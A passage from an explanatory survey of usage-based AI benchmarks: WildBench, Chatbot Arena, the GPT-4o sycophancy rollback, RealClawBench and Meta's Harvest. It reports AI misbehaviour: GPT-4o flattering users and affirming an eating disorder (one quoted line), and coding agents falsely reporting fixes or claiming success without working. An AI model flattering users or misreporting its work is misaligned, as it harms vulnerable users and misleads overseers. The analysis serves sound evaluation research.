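High agreement with Arena votes also does not show that WildBench predicts how useful a model will be. Both methods measure which answer a person or model prefers after reading the answers. An Arena voter comparing two spreadsheet formulas may never try either one, and WildBench's judge cannot run them. If voters and the judge both favour confident, neatly organised answers, their rankings will agree whether or not the formulas work. Both may also favour longer answers. Average answer length alone has a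 correlation of 0.55 with the Arena ratings of the 14 models, either because voters like long answers or because better models write more.

Showing predictive validity would require data on what happened after the answer, such as whether the formula worked or the user returned with the same complaint. It would also help to know how often the judge and a person agree about a single answer, since a correlation between model averages can hide many individual disagreements.

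Lin and colleagues defend the comparison as the best available, because both sources contain hard requests from real users and nobody can match the two populations exactly. This is a fair case for using WildBench instead of collecting votes. A WB-Score run took about ten minutes and cost $5.

### How the hard tasks differ from the raw logs

WildBench is drawn from WildChat but is much less representative of it than that suggests. The language filter alone excludes more than half of the conversations. The toxicity filter removes safety-relevant requests that researchers need when they use WildChat to predict misbehaviour. Keeping one conversation per device also changes the population, since someone who used the chatbot every day counts the same as someone who tried it once.

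The difficulty filter has the most direct effect on scores. Lin and colleagues do not report how many requests it removed, so a reader can't tell what share of ordinary use the remaining tasks represent. The tasks are long, averaging 979 characters in the user's final request and 3,402 with the earlier conversation included. A model could improve a great deal on these tasks without getting better at the simple requests the filter removed.

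Lin and colleagues describe WildBench's mix of categories as natural because they sampled it to resemble WildChat's. But their published comparison is with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a test drawn from Chatbot Arena prompts, not with WildChat itself. Zhao and colleagues' figures don't allow that comparison either, because they put most writing into one broad category where WildBench has several. Even if the mixes matched exactly, the tasks within each category would still be unusually hard. This helps the test separate models, but an average score over the 1,024 tasks does not estimate how satisfied WildChat's users would have been.

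### How WildChat differs from current use

The best comparison for WildChat is the study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues, which covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, explains that its topic figures come from 1.58 million messages sent by logged-in adults. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and information seeking for 21.3%. The share of writing in WildChat is more than twice as high. The exact ratio is unreliable because the two studies define their categories differently and one counts messages, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain.

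The kind of writing seems to differ as well. About two-thirds of ChatGPT writing requests are for changes to the user's own text, according to United Nations University's account of the study, while games and role-play make up only 0.4% of messages. WildChat contains a lot of creative writing, and *WildVis* found more of it there than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about a million conversations.

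ChatGPT use has also changed since WildChat's collection ended. By mid-2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages involved making, analysing or finding multimedia such as images, but WildChat contains only text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, but WildBench has no non-English tasks.

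Large usage studies also have gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents technical work. Other products attract different users. Programming made up 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study, but The Decoder reports that coding was 35% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in February 2026. Results also depend on how conversations are classified. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report classifies them by what Claude produced, and finds that code and technical work account for only about a sixth of conversations in its chat and Cowork products.

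Some of today's AI use would not fit into WildBench. In Claude's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, so WildBench's five-turn limit would exclude more than half of these conversations. In the coding tool Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt, after which the model works on its own. Anthropic concludes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

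### WildBench in 2026

Lin and colleagues planned to update WildBench regularly and released two versions, in March and May 2024. The leaderboard on Ai2's WildBench page is still labelled version 2.

Newer logs exist, but they need cleaning. WildChat-4.8M, a larger release, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations in the later part of the data. This activity did not look like conversation, so the study avoided most of it by using only data from before September 2024. The original million conversations remain popular with researchers. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* annotated 100,000 of them to study how AI systems fail users.

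Few developers still seem to report WildBench scores. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Wild Bench* page listed eight models, all with scores reported by their own developers. In August, the top five models on AnotherWrapper's *Wild Bench* list were all from the French company Mistral. Its flagship, Mistral Large 3, tied for first at 68.5% with a much cheaper 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

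Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* page lists results for 71 models and marks the test as not saturated. The top scores leave room for improvement, but Mistral Large 3 ranks first, so the public lists probably omit the leading models of 2026. They therefore can't show whether WildBench would still distinguish between those models.

The scoring method will probably become a problem before the tasks do. In 2024 GPT-4o already scored 59.3 out of a possible 100 against Llama 2 70B. Two models far stronger than the baselines would both win almost every comparison by a wide margin and get nearly the same WB-Reward. GPT-4-Turbo would also have to judge answers better than any it could write. Ai2 could replace the judge and the baselines, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

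## Chatbot Arena: users' votes as the measure

WildBench uses a language model to grade answers, but on Chatbot Arena, the site that Lin and colleagues used to check WildBench's rankings, the person who wrote the request judges them. That person knows what they wanted, so the site needs no answer key or checklist. Visitors also supply new requests every day.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation. The original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), also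 filters out conversations that name a model or its maker. Before using the site, visitors must accept terms that let it publish their data.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports. Each model has a strength, written ξ, and the probability that model A beats model B is

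P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The published scores are scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit of ξ equals about 174 points. If A has 1300 points and B has 1200, their strengths differ by 100/174, or about 0.576, and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.576)), or about 64%. A 20-point lead gives only 53%, so a model can rank several places above another that voters like almost as much.

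By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The voters choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, observes that these voters skew towards software developers and may ask more puzzles and mathematics problems than other users. In one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

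Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena and now belongs to a company called Arena. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. The service's customers include the laboratories whose models Arena ranks, so Arena has a financial reason to keep them satisfied.

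### Arena-Hard: a fixed test from live traffic

A new model needs thousands of votes before its rating stabilizes, which is too slow for a developer comparing this week's version with last week's. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, an automatic procedure used to build a fixed test called Arena-Hard from the site's prompts.

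BenchBuilder started with 200,000 prompts. It removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English, then grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics by similarity of meaning. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. BenchBuilder discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. It then picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

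The scoring cost about $500. By comparison, Li and colleagues put the cost of GPQA's expert-written questions at more than $120,000.

An LLM judge grades a model by comparing the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates the two answers against each other on a five-point scale. It rates each pair once in each order, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

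Li and colleagues evaluate the test by two measures. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so that the two models can be told apart with some confidence. *Agreement* compares the test's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. A pair of models scores +1 if both rankings separate them confidently in the same order, −1 if both do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking doesn't separate them confidently. Agreement is the average score over all pairs. If seven of ten pairs score +1, one scores −1 and two score 0, agreement is (7 − 1) / 10, or 60%.

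The figures below cover 20 models. MT-Bench is a smaller set of hand-written questions, and the AlpacaEval version corrects for answer length.

| | Separability | Agreement with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| AlpacaEval | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| Chatbot Arena itself | 85.8% | – |

Under the stated definition, agreement can't be higher than separability, because every pair that a test fails to separate counts as zero. Yet the reported agreement is higher than separability for both Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Li and colleagues probably left out the pairs that Chatbot Arena could not separate, which would make all three agreement figures somewhat higher than the definition implies. Their best-known figure, a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena, comes from a comparison that uses only hard English prompts and corrects both rankings for style.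 The correlation with the site's general English ranking is 93.2%.

BenchBuilder's filter has a large effect on the ranking. It gave high scores to topics such as game development and mathematical proofs, and a low score to "Flirty Texting Strategies". Li and colleagues also ran it on 150,000 WildChat conversations and compared 250 of the selected prompts with 250 random ones. The selected prompts reached 88.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena, and the random ones reached 36.4%. The random prompts still separated 75.6% of the pairs, so they often produced a confident ranking that contradicted the voters'. The judge may be unreliable on vague or easy requests, or WildChat's users may need different things from a model than Arena's voters do. If the second explanation is right, the filter improves agreement by removing requests that matter to many people.

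### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues argue that large developers could gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena, even though it seems hard to cheat when nobody knows in advance what visitors will ask. They examined data on two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. More than half of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

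Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that a developer could privately test several versions of an unreleased model under code names and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the first three months of 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. In the same period they found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Part of the advantage is luck. If a developer enters 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

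Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to choose between two scores can pick the one that is higher by chance.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation. In one place they report that testing ten versions gained about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty gained about 50. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It calculates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The estimates differ partly because Arena's counts only luck, while the simulation also includes differences in how much voters like each version. Arena considers it a benefit if private testing helps a developer find the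 version that people prefer.

Llama 4 is a difficult case for that defence. Meta's entry reached second place in April 2025, but Meta released a different model to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the entry's answers as longer and more engaging, and users noticed that the public version lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. The site's operators said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference".

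### Access to Arena data and overfitting

Developers also learn from the prompts their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models took part in 40.9% of battles, and that an earlier figure of 8.8% had left out models such as Llama. The dispute was mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that these models tend to come from the biggest laboratories.

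Past prompts are useful to developers because some recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer who sees a fifth of the traffic can also learn which subjects, languages and kinds of question to train for, even if the wording of later prompts is new.

To test how much such training might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data (0%, 30% or 70%). On Arena-Hard, the three copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains did not carry over to tasks outside Arena.

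Arena objected that these results came from an LLM judge on a fixed test, so they did not prove that the model would gain votes on the live site. The objection is fair because, although Arena-Hard agreed well with the votes for models trained in other ways, the agreement might weaken for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

The comparison with MMLU is also weaker than it looks, because a model could get better at writing helpful answers without getting better at multiple-choice questions. Singh and colleagues did not test the three copies on another open-ended test such as WildBench. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a developer can *overfit* to live traffic, raising a model's score on that traffic without improving the model as much elsewhere. Fresh questions protect a test against memorised answers, but less so when each month's questions resemble the previous month's.

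### What Arena changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes since the dispute. In July 2025 the company limited how often the most repeated prompts count, which removed about 10% of votes. It also began weighting votes so that frequently shown models do not dominate the calculation. In September it began excluding people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. It also began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on them after release.

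Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions of an unreleased model and receive the results privately. Arena also continues to share conversations with developers to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time, and for the publication of every score.

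The "preliminary" label addresses lucky scores, which will fall as new votes come in. It does little about a version that a developer picked because its manner appeals to Arena's voters, since new voters will probably like it too. Arena has closed one gap that the Llama 4 case exposed. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

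### Correcting for length and formatting

Both voters and LLM judges tend to favour long answers with headings, bold type and lists. To separate style from substance, Arena and Li and colleagues add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. With one such term, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A − βd))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and β is the effect of that difference on voters, which the program estimates from all the votes. If two models are equally strong but βd is 0.3 in A's favour, A will win about 57% of the time. The uncorrected formula would count A's extra wins as greater strength, while the corrected one counts them as an effect of length.

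Li and colleagues tested the correction on Arena-Hard by telling one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to answer in different styles:

| Instruction to the model | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Without the correction, a single instruction to give more detail raised the score by nine points. The correction removed that advantage, but it also cut the heavily formatted version's score to almost seven points below the ordinary version's. The same model wrote both sets of answers, so the correction may penalise formatting too heavily. Some long answers are better because they cover more, but the formula doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding.

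The right correction also depends on the setting. In August 2025 Arena stopped correcting for style on its search leaderboard, after finding that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so it added a term to the formula for each bias. These corrections work for features that a program can measure, but an answer can also win votes by telling users what they want to hear.

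### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to the company's focus on short-term feedback. Its second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how the fault got through testing.

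In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It presents this as an early assessment, so the buttons' exact contribution is uncertain.

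Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI tracks thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage in such tests, and these users seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

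The A/B test failed because of its grading. Its requests were about as representative as a test can get, since they came from real users asking for things they wanted in the product itself. But OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to check it, so a fault that users liked could pass both times. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so it's unclear how strongly users preferred the update.

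A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer soon after reading it. This is good evidence when the user can check the result quickly, for example by running code, but much weaker evidence when the harm comes later or the user wants encouragement to do something unwise. OpenAI reports that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Someone who was really ill might have approved of that answer because it gave them what they asked for.

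OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which may reveal regrets that an immediate rating misses. But flattery can keep a person satisfied for a long time, so testing whether an answer serves the user also requires a standard that doesn't depend on the user's approval. OpenAI moved further in this direction by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committing to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

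Arena has also begun to measure more than approval. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks agents partly by signals from real sessions, such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. In October the company added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task, all of which a user may fail to notice before voting.

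Such signals can also be misleading. Agent Arena's original "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to cover every turn it can judge.

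## RealClawBench and Harvest: turning coding sessions into automatically scored tasks

When a user asks for working code, a program can often check the result without relying on the user's approval. But first someone has to recreate the situation in which the user asked. A developer who types "fix the failing test" has a particular version of the code open, certain software installed and an idea of what would count as a fix. The usage log records the message and what the agent did, but not files the agent never opened or requirements the developer never stated.

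*EDIT-Bench* (2025) dealt with a smaller version of this problem by collecting real edit requests through a code editor extension and pairing them with automatic tests. Two projects from 2026 attempt the same for agents that work across many files. RealClawBench reconstructs the user's files from the log and rewrites the request. Harvest, built at Meta, keeps the developer's exact words and runs the agent in the company's current codebase.

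### From 450,766 calls to 281 tasks

OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model read and edit files, run commands and use other tools. Lv, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, started from the logs of one organisation whose employees used OpenClaw in their ordinary work. They narrowed these logs down in seven steps:

| Stage | Number left | What the step did |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 450,766 | – |
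| Sessions | 110,170 | Grouped calls from the same session |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Dropped sessions in which the agent had no tools |
| Cleaned sessions | 40,713 | Dropped scheduled jobs, system templates and other automatic messages |
| High-quality requests | 6,995 | Dropped duplicates, greetings, unclear requests and anything containing secrets |
| Scorable sessions | 5,260 | Dropped failed or unclear sessions without a final state that a program could check |
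| Candidate tasks | 414 | Built an instruction, a workspace and a verifier |
| Final tasks | 281 | Dropped ambiguous or unstable tasks after human review |

About one in 270 sessions with tools became a task. The steepest drop was from 5,260 scorable sessions to 414 candidates, but much of it was probably due to sampling. Lv and colleagues chose candidates so that common types of task made up roughly the same share as in the log, with a minimum number for rare types.

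### Rebuilding the workspace and the request

Each task has an instruction, a starting workspace and a verifier. Lv and colleagues rebuild the workspace from evidence in the session, such as the files involved, the software they depend on and where the output should go. If the original work relied on a private service, they replace the service with a prepared substitute or reject the task.

They also rewrite the request so it makes sense on its own. The rewriter resolves references to earlier messages and removes private names, but must keep the type of task and must not add hints about the solution. The verifier is a Python program that inspects the files and printed output after the agent finishes. They remove tasks that call for subjective or aesthetic judgement.

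One published task asks for a script that generates an animated video about the chain rule in calculus. The rewritten instruction specifies the output path, the names of seven scenes, the picture size and a white background. The verifier checks that the script compiles, defines at least six of the scenes, has the right settings, and contains Chinese text and a formula. It doesn't check whether the animation explains the chain rule, so a script with nearly empty scenes could pass.

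A verifier can also be too strict. In another task, the agent must stop an error message from revealing users' access tokens. Over repeated runs, it passed 18 times and failed 26 times. In some of the failed runs, the agent made a mostly correct edit but left out a confirmation phrase that the instruction required. In others, it deleted essential functions but reported that the leak was fixed.

False reports like these are a good reason to inspect the workspace. Lv and colleagues compared two LLM judges with human verdicts on 281 cases. A judge that saw only the task, the rubric and the agent's final output agreed with the humans in 31.7% of cases. A judge that also saw the verifier's checks and records of the agent's actions agreed in 81.5%. The comparison does not cover the verifiers, which determine the published scores, so it doesn't show how often they pass bad work or fail good work.

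### Measuring the distance between a test and a log

Lv and colleagues measure representativeness with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares two sets of proportions. If P is the share of each category in the log, Q is its share in the test and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all categories. The result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the log and the test have no category in common.

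Suppose a log is half bug fixes and half questions, while a test drawn from it is 75% bug fixes and 25% questions. M is then 62.5% bug fixes and 37.5% questions. The first sum is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.625) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.375), or about 0.047. The second is about 0.051. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.049.

Lv and colleagues compared the 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions with tools and report divergences of 0.029 for task type, 0.023 for the number of user messages, 0.045 for the number of available tools and 0.023 for the number of tool calls. They conclude that the filtering preserved the distribution of real use. As the example shows, a value below 0.05 can still hide a noticeable difference. With a divergence of 0.029, about a fifth of the tasks could have to change type to match the log. The task types also match partly because the sampling aimed for that.

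The reference group is also flawed, because the next cleaning step removed nearly half of those 76,155 sessions as automatic traffic. The 40,713 cleaned sessions better reflect what people asked for. The final tasks are also close to those, with divergences between 0.016 and 0.039.

In the same paper, Lv and colleagues report a divergence of 0.146 for RealClawBench when comparing it with other benchmarks. That figure uses a shared set of categories that could fit the tasks of every benchmark, whereas the lower figures use categories designed for RealClawBench. The choice of categories affects the result because merging two categories can lower a divergence but never raise it. Lv and colleagues do not reconcile the 0.146 with the lower figures, and each is comparable only with figures calculated in the same way.

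On the shared categories, the next closest benchmark is WildClawBench, at a distance of 0.283. SWE-bench is at 0.615, and the web-browsing test WebArena is at 1. RealClawBench should be the closest, since it is the only one sampled from this log. Its distance is still substantial, because 27.1% of its tasks would have to change category to match the log exactly.

Lv and colleagues also look for signs of real use in the wording of tasks. They find explicit constraints in 91.8% of RealClawBench's instructions and 42.3% of SWE-bench's. But they count constraints in the rewritten instructions, and rewriters may have added some to make the tasks scorable.

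### Scores on the original and later logs

Lv and colleagues ran 14 models three times on every task, using the same harness and a ten-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, with 65.8% of tasks solved, and it solved 75.1% at least once in three attempts.

The 65.8% is a plain average over the 281 tasks. Lv and colleagues also define a score weighted by demand:

S(A) = Σ p(c) × r(c)

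Here p(c) is the estimated share of category c in the log, and r(c) is the proportion of tasks in that category that model A solves. If querying code or data makes up 40% of real sessions, it counts for 40% of the score, no matter how many querying tasks the test contains.

The mix of task types could affect which model comes first. GPT-5.5 averaged 65.0%, close behind Claude. It was better at creating files (70.2% against 66.1%) but worse at querying (64.4% against 68.6%), and file creation is 20% of the test while querying is 31%. If the test were 35% file creation, 20% querying, 20% code fixing, 15% project building and 10% command execution, GPT-5.5 would lead by 0.3 points. A lead of less than a point on 281 tasks could easily be due to chance.

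To find out whether the method could be reused, Lv and colleagues applied it unchanged to a later period. From 11,638 sessions with tools, they obtained 34 new tasks. The share of cleaned sessions that were scorable was similar in the two periods, at 12.9% and then 14.6%. The ranking of models changed:

| Model | Original 281 tasks | Later 34 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 61.8% |
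| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.7% | 44.1% |

With 34 tasks, the standard error of a score near 62% is about eight points. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is about three tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6's rise from twelfth place to fifth may mean little. The rerun shows that the method still works on new logs, but is too small to show whether the models' relative abilities on this organisation's work had changed.

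### How Harvest ties prompts to merged code

Meta builds Harvest with a procedure called REAP. *ProdCodeBench* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the project under its original name. The tasks come from conversations between Meta's developers and an AI assistant in their code editor. The editor records when a developer accepts AI-written code and whether that code survives in the change finally merged into the company's codebase, so REAP can link a prompt to the code that resulted from it.

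REAP keeps only conversations with a single prompt, and only merged changes that came from a single conversation. Otherwise the prompt might not contain everything the developer asked for. An LLM classifier removes requests that automated tests can't check, such as requests for documentation or changes to a page's appearance. Other filters remove automatic messages. They also remove prompts that refer to the merged change by number, because an agent could look up the change and copy the solution.

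The remaining prompts are word for word what developers typed. Many contain internal abbreviations or refer to earlier changes, and some ask the agent to find an existing example and apply the same pattern elsewhere. An outside agent has to work out these references from the codebase, as it would in real use.

SWE-bench gives the agent the code as it was before the fix, but Meta can't easily do this. Its developers share one enormous codebase, and their search services mainly index the current version. Some of the tools needed to build old code expire after as little as 30 days. REAP therefore starts with the current codebase and reverses only the change that answered the prompt. It drops the task if later changes conflict with the reversal.

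This approach keeps the company's tools working, but it doesn't fully restore the developer's situation. It leaves out any edits the developer had not yet saved to the shared codebase, which Jha and colleagues plan to record in future. The reversal can also give away the answer, because a tool that displays recent local changes might show the agent exactly which lines REAP removed.

REAP next needs tests that fail without the merged change and pass with it. It searches for existing tests that might be related, and an LLM agent reads the code to decide whether the change could affect each one. This step removes tests that had failed for unrelated reasons. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the agent's decisions for the first version, they agreed with 12. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 93%.

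REAP then runs each test three times on the code without the change. The first two are warm-ups that absorb temporary faults in the computer's setup, and the third decides whether the test counts as failing. REAP assumes that the test passes once the change is restored. A single deciding run can't reliably catch a test that fails at random, because a test that fails 20% of the time will be counted as failing that often. Harvest therefore also depends on the earlier steps to remove unreliable tests.

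Five models each solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the resulting 132 tasks. Outsiders can't check the tasks because the code and prompts are private.

### What Meta used the tests to compare

Companies often want to know whether a new model or tool will help their developers. Jha and colleagues explain that an A/B test takes weeks to give a reliable answer and may expose developers to a worse product. A benchmark built from past requests is faster and gives every candidate the same tasks.

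One case study compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 Codex in two harnesses. The basic one had simple search tools, while the other had about three times as many tools, including ones for navigating code and checking it for errors. In the basic harness, Claude did significantly better than GPT-5.1 Codex, which spent 48.5% of its tool calls on searches and often reached the step limit before finishing. In the fuller harness, searches fell to 11.6% of GPT-5.1 Codex's calls, and the two models performed similarly.

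A company that tested the models only in the basic harness might have paid for a different model instead of the better search tools it needed. In the study, adding files in which developers had described their coding conventions raised the solve rate in the basic harness, and helped most with programming languages that Meta uses in unusual ways.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), from a later Meta project, describes an AI agent that assembles coding benchmarks from merged changes, so a team can quickly build a test for a single decision. In a trial, the researchers built 40 tasks in under an hour and used them to test two add-ons for a coding agent. The first instructed the agent to make no edits and claim success, and the pass rate fell from 76% to zero. The second made the agent describe its work in Early Modern English. The pass rate fell to 66%, but with 38 comparable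 tasks, the drop could have been due to chance. A test this small can detect a disastrous change, but it will miss many smaller ones that still matter.

### What scorability leaves out

Because RealClawBench and Harvest both rely on verifiers, they leave out requests that are hard to score, and these differ from the rest.

In *SWE-chat*, a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. Harvest excludes requests for explanations because they produce no code to test. RealClawBench keeps some by asking for an answer that a program can match, and its largest category is querying code or data. But a program that looks for expected content can't judge whether an explanation would help a confused colleague.

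Requests that need taste or judgement may also be harder. *GoldiBench* (2026) found that, on image-editing tasks from an existing benchmark, agents succeeded on 85% of those that asked for an operation in the program's interface but only 39% of those that did not name a tool. The two groups also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. If coding follows the same pattern, a test limited to checkable outcomes will make agents look more capable than their users find them.

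K-Bench instead keeps scientists' requests that have no answer key, which makes its grades less certain. Shahidi and colleagues' project is a partial compromise. An LLM judge compares the agent's code with the merged version, so the project can use merged changes that have no suitable tests. It takes the instruction from the title and summary of the change, so it loses the developer's original wording. Human experts rated six of 30 sampled tasks poor and found five of 58 verdicts wrong. In all five, the judge had failed an agent for omitting details that the task never mentioned.

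Shahidi and colleagues also select tasks that separate models. In one benchmark, two models passed 70% and 68% of the tasks, which was closer than the project's rules allow. The agent that builds the benchmarks then looked for larger code changes and replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. On the new set, the models scored 67% and 59%. The new test distinguishes those two models more clearly, but it is less representative of the team's work.

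### What developers accepted and what they rejected

Harvest filters its tasks further by drawing them only from work that a developer accepted from an earlier agent and colleagues then approved. In the first version, about 65% of the merged changes consisted entirely of AI-written code. Jha and colleagues warn that such tasks partly test whether a model can reproduce what it, or a related model, has already done. RealClawBench has a weaker form of the same bias because it drops failed sessions that lack a checkable result.

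In real use, users often reject an agent's work. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved changes, and that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. A better model would help most with these failures. But if a new model can do a task that the old one always got wrong, Harvest cannot measure the improvement, because the old model's failure kept the task out of the test.

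The single-prompt rule removes more of these cases. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) found that half of the coding sessions it examined had only one user message and a third had three or more. Long sessions include those in which the agent misunderstood and the developer had to explain again.

All of this should make Harvest easier than real use, yet the best model solved only 58.2% of its tasks. Since an earlier agent had contributed to an accepted solution for each task, the benchmark probably causes some of the failures. A developer may have finished the job by hand, or the agent may have relied on unsaved edits that the benchmark doesn't restore. The tests may also require details that the prompt doesn't mention, as in SWE-bench Verified. Harvest is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often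 they would succeed for Meta's developers.

REAP's filters also remove some kinds of coding tasks more often than others. The relevance check keeps about 84% of requests for new features but only about 60% of tasks that remove unused code, since deleting code rarely makes a failing test pass.

### Why matching task types doesn't preserve difficulty

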